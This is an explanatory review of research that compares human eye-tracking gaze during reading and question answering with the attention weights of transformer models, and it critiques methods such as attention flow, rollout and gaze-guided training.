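Tokens with a higher m_i get more weight. This method needs gaze data for every text the model answers questions about, whereas Malmaud and colleagues' model needs it only during training.

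The eye movements came from four existing collections in which people read the texts without seeing these questions. Software generated the questions afterwards, and the researchers removed those that made no sense. The gaze values for a text are therefore the same whichever question the model is answering. They can mark words that are long, rare or difficult, but not the words that matter for a particular answer.

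The models had to mark the answer in the text. Zhang and Hollenstein tried two gaze measures, the duration of the first fixation on a word and the total reading time. They scaled each in three ways and reported the most accurate version for each model. For ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer, average accuracy over five runs rose from 81.6% without gaze to 82.9% with it, or five more correct answers on about 410 test questions. The standard deviations across runs were 1.2 points without gaze and 1.6 with it, so the gain could easily be chance, even before considering that they reported the best of six versions. BERT's average rose from 77.9% to 78.7%, and its standard deviation rose from 1.0 to 2.1 points.

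A pilot experiment with ALBERT raises further doubts. Accuracy was 2.4% with the largest gaze values and peaked at 81.3% when the values were ten thousand times smaller. The paper gives this best scale as 10e−4, which is 0.001 if taken literally. Adding 0.001 to a token's score changes its weight by only about 0.1%, which is too little to guide the model much. Making the values ten times smaller again lowered accuracy to 74.9%, although the model should then have behaved almost as if it had no gaze data. The variation between runs was presumably larger than any effect of gaze.

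The researchers think a model benefits from the kind of information its own attention lacks. But first fixations helped ALBERT most, and the researchers associate these with simple word properties, which they expect ALBERT's attention to preserve.

Zhang and Hollenstein also tested the method on SQuAD, a standard collection of answer-span questions. They had to use gaze predicted by another model, and the best versions gained only about 0.4 points. The 2025 review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* credits the method with improving performance on SQuAD, but Zhang and Hollenstein describe the advantage of predicted gaze as not significant.

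*Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020), a separate paper from the study of movie plots, has more informative controls. It tests paraphrasing and sentence shortening, not question answering. One part of the network predicts fixation durations, which the network multiplies into its attention scores. On paraphrasing, the network scored 28.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference sentence, against 27.8 without the gaze part. A network of the same size whose gaze part started from random values scored 27.1, so the gain didn't come just from the extra parameters. However, the network keeps adjusting its gaze predictions while it learns the task, so by the end they may no longer resemble people's fixations.

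### Gaze recorded during the task

OneStop, which Berzak and colleagues published in December 2025, offers more data for repeating the first experiment. It has 360 readers, which gives ten readers per combination in each group instead of 7.5. The average reading times should be somewhat less noisy, but the dataset still has 486 different questions, which limits how precisely researchers can measure a model's accuracy. Berzak and colleagues mention fine-tuning and pre-training language models among the dataset's intended uses. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses a companion dataset with 278 non-native speakers, 124 of whom had a preview.

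In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on OneStop's preview gaze to work out the question from a person's eye movements rather than to answer it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini to write the question a person had seen, given a list of the words the person fixated, the duration of each fixation and the direction of the next saccade. Other models chose among the paragraph's three questions, two of which share a critical span. The researchers report considerable success at choosing the question and some progress at writing it. They also trained the same language models without eye movements, because a model can guess a plausible question from the paragraph alone. This work shows that preview gaze contains information about the question, but not that a model can use that information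 to answer better.

In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) trained attention weights directly to match human gaze on charts. They recorded the gaze of 32 students answering yes-or-no questions about the charts. They fine-tuned vision-language models with an added loss for the squared difference between the gaze map and the model's attention map, averaged over heads and early layers. Three models gained 1.2, 1.5 and 2.6 points in accuracy over fine-tuning on the answers alone. A fourth, already trained on more than 120,000 charts, gained a nonsignificant 0.2 points. The attention maps also became more like people's gaze. But the results of Malmaud and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the answers alone is a weak comparison, because a map of the relevant bars and labels, made without eye tracking, might have helped just as much.

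Some researchers now use gaze to train reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spreads each word's reading time over its neighbors, since readers also take in some of the text around a fixation. In one setting, this raised accuracy to 74.8%, from 69.2% with the same reading times left unspread. Another model had predicted these times from the text, so they don't show how anyone read the responses while deciding between them.

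### The same accuracy with different attention

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, measured accuracy and similarity to human gaze separately. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched pictures. A large model used the fixations to write reasoning in which every step refers to a point in the picture. They trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on this reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but used no gaze.

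Alignment in the table measures how much better the model's points predict where people looked than a map that treats all places alike. Each additional bit doubles the predicted probability of people's fixations. When the researchers predicted one half of the human data from the other, the alignment was 1.97 bits.

| How the reasoning used gaze | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
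| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with fixations from other examples | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

When the large model could leave out some fixations and add other points, the smaller model was exactly as accurate as it was without gaze. It was still more human-like in where it pointed, and its points were more often on or near the part of the picture that the reasoning described (84.1% of cases, against 79.8% without gaze).

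Requiring a step for every fixation made the model more human-like at first but lowered its accuracy by about eight points compared with using no gaze data. In this format, using fixations from other pictures removed nearly all the alignment but left accuracy unchanged.

An accuracy gain can show that eye movements contain something useful for the task, provided that controls such as shuffled gaze or gaze from ordinary reading help less, but not that the model now processes a text or picture as people do. The extra target may just make training more stable, as the Dundee reading times seem to have done. Or the model may learn from people which words matter and then combine them in its own way. A model could also gain nothing from imitating gaze because it had already learned the useful strategy that people use. Some human habits may not be worth copying. For example, people look back at a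 word partly because they can't keep the whole text in memory, a limit that transformers don't share.

Similarity to people can also increase without training on gaze. Reinforcement learning to answer correctly raised alignment from 0.71 to 0.99 bits in the version without gaze, and from 0.84 to 1.15 bits in the version with fixations as suggestions. The increase in the second version came mostly from the model's points covering more of the places where people looked. The share of human fixations near one of its points grew from 42% to 60%, while the share of its points near a human fixation stayed at about 84%.

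## Exam passages: predicting reading time from 144 attention heads

A model's attention may also come to resemble people's when the model learns only to answer questions. Zou and colleagues tested this with English exam passages by comparing people's reading times with the attention weights of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. A regression on these weights predicted reading times with a correlation of about 0.5. Fine-tuning the models on exam questions improved the predictions only for questions about details.

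Zou and colleagues conclude that the demands of the task explain how people distribute their attention, but I think their evidence supports a more limited claim.

Knowing the question changes which words people look at, and fine-tuned models capture some of that change. But most of the correlation with reading time was there before fine-tuning, and even transformers with random parameters reached a correlation of about 0.3.

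### Questions about details and about the whole passage

The passages came from *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a collection of almost 100,000 questions on about 28,000 passages, which English teachers had written for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Zou's team selected 800 high-school questions, each with its own passage of 117 to 456 words. Of these, 520 are local questions, which ask about a particular cause, fact or inference, such as what a visitor to Scotland will probably see. The other 280 are global questions, which ask about the theme of the whole passage, its best title or the writer's purpose.

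Experiment 1 used 102 Chinese university students with good English, 25 of whom read each passage. They saw the question, then the passage for up to two minutes, then the question again with four options. A correct answer earned between 1.5 and 0.5 yuan, depending on reading speed, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Students took about 42 seconds per passage, or 457 words a minute, which is almost twice the normal speed of a native reader. They answered 77.9% of the questions correctly.

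Matching words doesn't work on these questions, though it did on many of Hahn and Keller's news stories. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. A program that chose the option whose words looked most like those in the passage got 25.6%, and one that compared word meanings got 27.3%.

Other people marked the key words for each question, with at least 26 annotators per passage choosing up to five words each. A new person then tried to answer from those words alone, and the researchers discarded the set if that person failed. A word's relevance is the share of surviving sets that include it, so a word in 15 of 20 sets scores 0.75.

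These scores are probably better for local questions. *PALRACE* (2021), which describes the annotations, reports that people given the whole passage averaged 76.7% correct on the three local types and 78.8% on the three global types. With only the key words, they averaged 75.9% and 67.6%. Five key words were almost as useful as the whole passage for finding a detail, but not for judging what the passage was about. Some useless sets of key words must also have been kept, since a person who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

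### From the start token to a predicted reading time

Each transformer receives a start token called CLS, then the passage, then the question joined to one of the options. After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the CLS vector by a learned vector to get a score for the option. A softmax then turns the four options' scores into probabilities.

Zou and colleagues used a cross-validated linear regression to predict each word's reading time from the 144 weights that CLS assigns to it, one from each attention head. They always took the weights from the model's run with the correct option. The fine-tuned models answered 73% of the questions correctly, so for about a quarter of the questions the weights show how the model processed the correct option but not the option it chose.

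### Correlations from 0.1 to 0.5

These are the approximate correlations between predicted and actual reading times in Experiment 1:

| Prediction from | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Stanford Attentive Reader, one weight per word | 0.1 |
| Similarity to the words of the question | 0.2 |
| Untrained transformers, 144 weights | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned transformers, average of the 144 weights | 0.3 |
| Pre-trained transformers, 144 weights | 0.5 |
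| Fine-tuned transformers, 144 weights | above pre-trained for local questions, no different for global ones |

A correlation of 0.5 means the weights account for about a quarter of the variation in reading time within a passage. How good this is depends on how well one reader's times predict another's, which the researchers don't report.

Fine-tuning improved the predictions for all three types of local question but for none of the three types of global question. In the first version of the paper, Zou and colleagues report p-values of 0.0002 or less for the local types and above 0.5 for the global types. The difference is possibly because the words relevant to global questions tend to be near the start of the passage, where readers also spent more time. A model may not need training on the questions to predict that people will read the opening carefully. The words relevant to local questions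 are spread fairly evenly over the passage, so a model has to use the question to find them.

The researchers then removed the part of reading time that simpler properties could predict, including each word's position on the screen, length, frequency and surprisal. The transformers' weights still predicted the remaining reading time, with a correlation of about 0.3. The correlation was about 0.2 after the researchers also removed what the annotators' relevance scores could predict.

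The weights therefore predict some variation in reading time that these properties miss, but this needn't come from a deeper understanding of the question. The researchers removed only linear effects. If reading time rises steeply between short and medium words but levels off for long ones, part of the effect of length remains for the attention weights to predict. The relevance scores are also imperfect, and a model could do better by identifying relevant words that few annotators had room to include. A reviewer for eLife, which published the study, raised this last point, and Zou and colleagues replied that the annotators together gave a nonzero score to an average of 21.1 words for local questions and 26.1 for global ones.

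### What random parameters and 144 coefficients can do

An untrained transformer has learned no English and can answer the questions only at chance, but its attention weights predicted reading times better than those of the Stanford Attentive Reader, which answered 47.6% of the questions correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that simpler models fail to predict both human performance and human attention.

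Zou and colleagues added the untrained models after a reviewer asked which properties of the transformers made them fit human reading. They concluded that architecture and training both contribute to human-like attention. But the score of 0.3 may come more from the tokenizer and the regression than from anything human-like in the architecture.

With the usual small random parameters, a transformer spreads its attention fairly evenly over tokens, so adding up the weights of a word's tokens gives long words higher scores. The Attentive Reader treats each word as one unit, so it doesn't get this advantage. The regression can also use small accidental differences between heads. If a random head gives "the" slightly more weight than other words, it will tend to do so in every passage, because "the" always starts out as the same vector. The regression can then learn that people look only briefly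 at words this head favors. Each position in the input also has its own vector, so the regression can similarly learn that people read more slowly at the start.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of brain responses to language, describes random-weight models as a test of whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and a fitted readout. On that view, the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 with pre-training is the important result.

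In a close parallel from research on brain activity, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that sentence length and position fully explained why an untrained GPT-2 could predict the brain activity of people reading short passages. They had added up the token vectors in each sentence, so the sums reflected sentence length, much as a word's summed attention weights reflect its length.

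Untrained networks also add little to predictions of reading time once the regression includes simple text properties. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) tested this using a measure other than attention weights: how deep in a network its prediction of a word settles. In Provo, a collection of eye-tracking data, adding this measure from each of four untrained networks made predictions of total reading time slightly worse. In GECO, another collection, two of the four gave small but significant improvements.

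The researchers describe the models as "blind to the human eye-tracking data", which is true of the networks but not of the regression, whose 144 coefficients are fitted to that data. Overfitting is probably not a serious concern in Experiment 1, since the researchers tested each regression on new passages and had plenty of data. At the average reading speed and time, a passage has about 320 words, so even the 80 passages with purpose questions provide some 25,000 words.

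Two reviewers objected to this, one of them because the Attentive Reader had only a single predictor. Zou and colleagues responded by averaging the 144 weights without any fitting, which gave the correlation of 0.3. That is still significantly higher than the Attentive Reader's 0.1, and it is better evidence that the models' attention itself resembles people's. But the average also gives more weight to words with more tokens, so part of the advantage may again come from word length.

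The researchers also report that more than 85% of the heads were significant predictors of reading time in a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between readers and questions. This is weak support, because most heads in the untrained BERT were significant too. With so many words in the data, even a very weak relationship can be significant.

### First reading and rereading, shallow and deep layers

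Zou and colleagues draw a parallel between the stages of human reading and the layers of a transformer. They compared gaze duration, which measures the first reading of a word, with the number of times people reread it. Word length, frequency and surprisal influenced both measures similarly, but question relevance influenced rereading more. Hahn and Keller found something similar in news stories, where a preview mainly increased the time people spent returning to the answer.

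The researchers also tested how well text features and relevance to the question predicted the attention weights of each head in the models. In untrained models, the weights reflected text features in every layer. Pre-training strengthened this link in the shallow layers, which are closest to the input, and weakened it in the deep ones. Fine-tuning weakened it further in the deep layers and made their weights sensitive to relevance. The shallow layers thus resemble first reading and the deep layers rereading.

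The parallel between a model's layers and the stages of human reading is appealing but loose. A fine-tuned model has to gather the information for its answer in the CLS vector by the last layer, so it isn't surprising that attention to relevant words appears late. People reread because of something they noticed, forgot or failed to understand, while a transformer runs through the same layers for every passage. A more direct test would be whether shallow heads predict gaze duration better than deep heads do, and whether deep heads better predict rereading.

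The results from human readers are also less clear-cut than the paper's discussion suggests. According to the discussion, relevance affects only how often people reread a word, but in the first version's tables relevance also significantly predicted gaze duration. The rereading analysis excludes words that nobody reread, so the two measures cover different sets of words.

Other researchers have found that relevance affects first reading. *Selective attention to question-relevant text information precedes high-quality summaries* (León, Moreno and colleagues, 2019) cites several eye-tracking studies in which people spent longer on relevant text both when they first read it and when they looked back. *The Effect of Relevance on Children's Multiple Text Reading* (Häikiö, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 Finnish schoolchildren spent longer on relevant parts of science texts on the first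 pass.

The size of the unit explains some of this. If a reader goes back three words within a sentence, a study of sentences counts the extra time as first reading, while a study of words counts it as rereading. But unit size can't explain all of it, because Häikiö and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which children looked longer at individual relevant words the first time they read them.

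### Mixed questions, native readers and no preview

The other three experiments used 96 of the passages, 16 for each type of question, with 20 new readers in each. The last column gives p-values from the first version of the paper for the gain from fine-tuning on local questions:

| Experiment | Readers | Question preview | Order of questions | Words per minute | Gain from fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
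| 1 | Chinese | yes | one type at a time | 457 | p = 0.003 |
| 2 | Chinese | yes | mixed | 298 | p = 0.003 |
| 3 | native English | yes | mixed | 506 | p = 0.041 |
| 4 | Chinese | no | mixed | 225 | p = 0.814 |

For global questions, fine-tuning made no significant difference in any experiment.

When the questions came in mixed order, people read more slowly and relevance had less influence on their reading times. Zou and colleagues infer that the readers in Experiment 1 had developed a strategy for each type of question. This is plausible, since someone who expects another question about the title can concentrate on the opening. But the readers in Experiment 1 also had much more practice, with up to 200 questions of the same type over several days.

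Native speakers were about as accurate as the Chinese readers and much faster, but relevance affected their reading times less. Fine-tuning improved the predictions only slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process an easy passage so efficiently that they need no extra time for relevant words. They may instead give these words more attention without looking at them for longer. If so, reading time is a poorer measure of attention for skilled readers.

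Twenty native speakers are too few to establish how large the effect is. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) uses the OneStop data, in which 60 native speakers read each paragraph with a question preview and 60 read it without one. Running the same regressions on these data would give a much more reliable estimate.

Experiment 4 provides the best evidence that the question matters. People read the passage for up to 90 seconds before seeing the question, and fine-tuned models predicted their reading times no better than pre-trained ones did. Relevance no longer predicted reading times for local questions either. Word length can't explain why this effect disappeared. Relevant words tend to be long nouns and verbs, which people look at for longer anyway, but that was also true in Experiment 2, where people knew the question.

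In Experiment 4, the bonus depended only on how long people took to reread the passage after seeing the question, so they had no financial reason to hurry the first time. They read thoroughly and then spent only 2.4 seconds on average rereading. Experiments 2 and 4 therefore differ in time pressure as well as preview, which complicates the comparison between them.

Global questions are the other complication. The paper's text states that relevance did not predict reading times without a preview, but in the first version's tables it did for global questions (p = 0.003). For those questions, its effect without a preview did not differ significantly from its effect on native speakers who had one (p = 0.496). This makes sense if words that convey a passage's theme attract readers whether or not they have seen a question about it. The evidence that a preview changes reading in the way the models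 predict therefore comes mainly from local questions.

### Does the task explain where people look?

Zou and colleagues make their claim at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. Transformers and people work very differently, but both have to find the information that answers the question. The transformers learned to do this without eye-tracking data, so if their attention weights still predict human reading times, the shared task is a possible cause.

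The researchers extend this to reading without a question. Pre-training is also a form of task optimization, because the models learn to predict missing words from their context, and it was enough to predict reading times in Experiment 4. This extension makes the claim harder to refute, because every trained model has been optimized for something, and success by either the pre-trained or the fine-tuned model counts as support. The people in Experiment 4 were also doing a different task from predicting words, since they were preparing for an unknown question.

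The eLife assessment called the evidence "convincing", and the reviewers were mostly positive. But one pointed out in the first round that Zou and colleagues never derive the attention distribution that would be best for the task. They extract 144 distributions and fit a combination of them to human reading times. Hahn and Keller's NEAT, by contrast, produces a single fixation probability for each word from an explicit objective.

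After this, the researchers no longer described the models' weights as "the optimal attention distribution" but as a set of weights optimized for the task. They also replaced the abstract's conclusion that attention in reading can be interpreted as a consequence of task optimization with an account of how task optimization modulates attention, which is closer to what the experiments show.

Another reason to doubt that the models' weights are optimal for people is that the readers earned more if they read quickly, so they had an incentive to limit their fixations. NEAT also penalizes each fixation. A transformer has no penalty for attending to a word, and its weights sum to one however easy the question is, so the best distribution for a transformer may be a bad one for someone trying to read quickly.

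The same reviewer proposed a stronger test. If people read differently for local and global questions, a model trained on one type should better predict how people read for that type. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on either the local or the global questions. The models got better at answering the questions, with ALBERT's average loss on validation questions falling from 1.16 to 0.76, but their attention weights predicted reading times no better. The researchers think a few hundred questions were too few, since the original fine-tuning had used 87,866, including similar ones. They may be right, but the drop in loss shows that the models learned something from the extra training. The reviewer still listed the result as a weakness after the revision.

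The researchers also tested the objection that the word features had an unfair disadvantage. They had originally estimated word frequency from a collection of 100 million words, far less text than BERT's training data, and surprisal from a simple model that used only the two preceding words. They recalculated frequency from BERT's own training texts and surprisal from GPT-2. The new surprisal values correlated only at 0.59 with the old ones, but the results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the transformers did well merely because of better estimates of how common or predictable each word was.

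A second reviewer asked whether the two kinds of attention are the same thing, given that reading time largely reflects how long a word takes to process. Zou and colleagues replied with reasons the two might have similar distributions. Relevant words help both people and models answer, and learning to predict words could make a model sensitive to surprisal. Longer words get more attention partly because they contain more tokens, which is a result of how the model's input is divided up rather than of optimizing attention for a task.

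RACE would allow a cleaner test of the claim, because it has about three and a half questions per passage. One could give a fine-tuned model a different question about the same passage and use its attention weights to predict the original reading times. The words, their lengths and positions would stay the same. If the predictions were as good as with the original question, the model's attention to the question would explain little of the match with human reading times.

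### Why earlier studies disagreed

Zou and colleagues also use their results to suggest why the two 2020 studies disagree about whether a transformer's attention weights match reading times. The last layer of a fine-tuned model mostly reflects question relevance, which has only a weak effect on native speakers' reading times, so any correlation between that layer's attention weights and reading times should be weak and may not appear in every study. Shallower layers reflect text features, which affect native and non-native readers alike, so their attention weights should match reading times more reliably.

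The results for layers and readers support each part of this explanation, but not yet the whole. Experiments 2 and 3 could be used to test it directly, because Chinese and native readers saw the same passages and questions. If the explanation is right, a regression on only the 12 heads of the last layer should fit the native readers worse than the Chinese readers. With all 144 heads, the fine-tuned models predicted both groups about equally well, as expected if text features account for most of the fit.

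Hahn and Keller's recurrent network, NEAT, successfully modeled how people read with a question in mind, whereas the recurrent Attentive Reader did badly on the exam passages. Zou and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network may be enough for questions that people can answer by matching words, while questions that require inference need a transformer. But the two recurrent networks also differ in how they read. NEAT learned which words to skip, with a penalty for every fixation, while the Attentive Reader receives every word without penalty. Running NEAT on the exam passages, or the transformers on the news stories, would help separate the effect of the questions from that of the models.

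## Which way of extracting attention agrees best with gaze

Zou and colleagues fitted a regression that weighted each of 144 attention heads by how much it helped predict reading times. Most researchers instead use a fixed formula that isn't fitted to eye-tracking data. Some formulas average the attention weights of a single layer, some combine the weights of several layers, and others trace the model's output back to the input words. For the same readers and sentences, the correlation with reading time can be 0.1 with one formula and 0.6 with another. But the formulas that agree best with gaze aren't the ones that best identify the words a correct answer depends on.

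### Tracing weights back to the words

The simplest scores average the attention weights over the heads of the first or last layer. In the first layer, each vector still represents one token and its position, so a high weight on "1932" is a weight on that word. By the last layer, such a weight may mostly reflect information that position has gathered from other words, as with MCAN's weights for the question.

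Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways around this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start by correcting for residual connections, which add a token's old vector to its new one, so that some of the old content passes straight through the layer. If W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the corrected table is

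A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Attention rollout treats each corrected weight as the share of information that one position gets from another, and multiplies the tables of all the layers together. Take a text of two words, "In 1932", and a model with two layers. Each cell shows the original weight and then the corrected one:

| Query | Layer 1, weight on "In" | Layer 1, weight on "1932" | Layer 2, weight on "In" | Layer 2, weight on "1932" |
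| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "In" | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| "1932" | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

Information from the input word "In" can reach the final vector of "1932" through the first-layer position of "In", which contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or through the first-layer position of "1932", which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The total is 0.36. The total for the input word "1932" is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64. The last layer's original weights give "In" 80%, but rollout gives it only 36%, partly because of the residual connections and partly because the position of "In" already contained a good deal of information from "1932".

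Attention flow treats the same corrected weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an input word's score is the most that can flow between it and the chosen position. For "In", the two paths can carry 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. For "1932", they can carry 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 1.0. Scaled to sum to one, the scores are 0.375 and 0.625, almost the same as with rollout. In a deeper model many paths share pipes, so one can't simply add up their capacities and needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which is slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a passage twice as long takes 16 times as much.

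Rollout and flow were tested on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. Each token's importance was measured by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69. On a larger model that classifies movie reviews, importance was measured with gradients instead, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Rollout and flow clearly improve on the last layer in the small model, but there is less reason to trust them in models of the size that researchers compare with readers.

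### Starting from the output

Rollout and flow estimate how much of a word reaches a position, but not what the model does with it. Attribution methods start instead from an output score f, such as the score for a particular answer. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a token's vector by the rate at which f changes with that entry, then adds up the products:

s_i = Σ_k x_ik · ∂f/∂x_ik

If the vector for "1932" is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. In a linear model, f would fall by exactly this amount if we replaced the vector with zeros. A transformer is not linear, so the estimate can be far off. A simpler method, gradient-based saliency, uses only the length of the gradient, so it can't distinguish a word that raises the score from one that lowers it.

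Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output score layer by layer, working backward to the input tokens. Each unit's relevance goes to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For instance, if a unit with a relevance of 0.8 got three quarters of its input from another unit, the other unit receives 0.6. The total stays the same throughout. Ordinary gradients are unstable in transformers, so Brandl and colleagues (2024) treated certain parts of the attention mechanism and the normalization layers as constants when calculating gradients. They cite evidence that this makes the scores more faithful. It presumably also makes the scores miss a word's effect on where the model attends.

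### Twelve readers and two tasks

Brandl and colleagues (2022) compared several of these methods on ZuCo, a collection of eye movements from 12 native speakers of English. The participants read 400 sentences from movie reviews to judge their sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find a particular relation, such as the one between a person and their employer. Neither task is full question answering, but participants searching for a relation know what to look for, like readers who see the question before the text.

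The main alternative to the transformers was E-Z Reader, which psychologists introduced in 1998. It simulates a reader who recognizes words one after another. An early stage of recognizing a word triggers the planning of the next eye movement, and completing recognition moves attention to the next word. If the reader recognizes that word quickly enough, the eyes skip it. Short, frequent and predictable words take less time to recognize, and the model doesn't account for the reader's task. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times with its standard settings and averaged the reading times.

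These are Spearman correlations with people's reading times, calculated within each sentence and then averaged, so differences in sentence length can't inflate them:

| Score | Sentiment | Finding relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Rarity of the word | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
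| BERT, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer average | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| T5, last-layer average | 0.07 | 0.19 |

BERT's attention flow matches human gaze about as well as E-Z Reader does, slightly worse on sentiment and slightly better on relations. Averaging the last layer's attention instead gives almost no agreement with the same readers. Averaging over heads doesn't seem to be the main problem, because even choosing the last-layer head that best fit the readers for each sentence generally did worse than flow.

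They conclude that comparisons with gaze have to account for how information moves through the layers. Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation, that flow may do well mainly because it preserves the first layer's pattern, which the last-layer average discards. When they computed flow from BERT's first layer only, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.60, practically the same as from the last layer. Flow from the first layer combines no layers and is just that layer's attention, corrected for residual connections. The researchers also trained a small attention network from scratch on each task. Its attention weights correlated with reading times at 0.54 and 0.61, the second as high as BERT's flow, although it had no stack of transformer layers and no pre-training apart from its word vectors.

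The correlation of about 0.6 also drops within a single class of words. For the movie reviews, attention flow's correlation with reading times was only 0.16 among nouns and among verbs, and 0.12 among proper nouns. Much of the overall agreement therefore probably comes from differences between classes, such as people spending longer on nouns than on words like "the". Attention flow is much worse at predicting which nouns they look at longest. E-Z Reader was more consistent across word classes and did better on words that were hard to predict from the ones before.

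### Fine-tuning and the reader's task

Fine-tuning BERT on the two tasks hardly changed the correlations for attention flow, which stayed at 0.63 for sentiment and fell from 0.61 to 0.60 for relations. On exam passages, by contrast, fine-tuning improved predictions of reading time for questions about details.

The choice of method could explain this conflict. Fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers, but attention flow is limited by the smallest weight on each path, so a new pattern in the last few layers may barely affect it. The regression by Zou and colleagues gave every late head its own coefficient, so it could pick up such a pattern. Attention flow is probably a poor way to detect what a model has learned from a task, and the ZuCo result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning makes some heads attend more like human readers.

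Participants read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once to look for a relation and once for ordinary comprehension. Human reading times in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.72. BERT's flow correlated at 0.69 with ordinary reading and 0.62 with reading for a relation, and E-Z Reader at 0.57 and 0.53. The words were the same in both tasks, so their length and frequency can't explain the lower correlations when people read for a relation. For the last-layer average of the fine-tuned BERT, the correlation instead rose from 0.15 to 0.23. With 48 sentences this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that late layers contain some information about the task that flow misses, although they agree much less with reading times overall.

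### Adding words back in order of importance

Brandl and colleagues also tested how useful each ranking of words was to a model. In this input-reduction test, they gave a fine-tuned BERT a few of the highest-ranked words in the sentence, then added the rest in order. A good ranking raises the probability of the correct label after only a few words.

LRP produced the best rankings when applied to the two small networks trained from scratch, the attention network and a convolutional one. These scores agreed much less with gaze than BERT's flow did, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. Adding the rarest words first was worse than adding words at random, even though word rarity had correlated at 0.64 with reading times in the sentiment task. A high correlation with gaze therefore does not guarantee that a score identifies the words that matter for the task.

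When the task was to find a relation, human reading times gave a better ranking than attention flow from any of the transformers, and only the two small networks gave better ones. The ranking from flow was similar to the human one, but the information it missed seems to have been useful. This makes sense if flow captures how people read in general but not how they search for a relation. For sentiment, human reading times were only about as useful as those predicted by E-Z Reader, which doesn't take the task into account.

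To explain these results, the researchers point to entropy, which measures how evenly a score is spread:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is word i's share of the total. An even distribution over their sentences would have an entropy of 4.09 bits, which corresponds to about 17 words. In the relation task, human reading times had 3.38 bits, as if people had divided their time evenly among ten or eleven words. BERT's flow had 3.54 bits. LRP on the small attention network had 1.81, equivalent to three or four words. The researchers conclude that less concentrated scores tend to be less faithful to what the model's output depends on, and that both people and pre-trained models spread their attention more widely than the task requires.

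The pattern is real, but low entropy can't be what makes a ranking good, because the input-reduction test uses only the order of the words. Suppose three words have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring the scores and rescaling them gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.23 bits but leaves the order, and so the test result, unchanged. The small networks' scores more likely did well because they came from tracing back a prediction for the task, whereas flow doesn't depend on any prediction. Attention to words the model doesn't need may also be useful for people, who can't find the important words without reading some of the others.

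### Early layers in other comparisons

If first-layer attention explains why attention flow succeeded, it should also match gaze well on its own. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, using BERT models and readers of English, Dutch, German and Russian. Two of the team, Nora Hollenstein and Lisa Beinborn, had found in 2021 that gradient-based saliency matched English reading times much better than attention weights did. The larger comparison confirmed that last-layer attention was weakest, but first-layer attention and attention flow were about as good as saliency in most cases, with correlations from around 0.5 for readers of a novel to 0.8 for readers of German textbooks. None of the readers were trying to answer a question they had seen beforehand.

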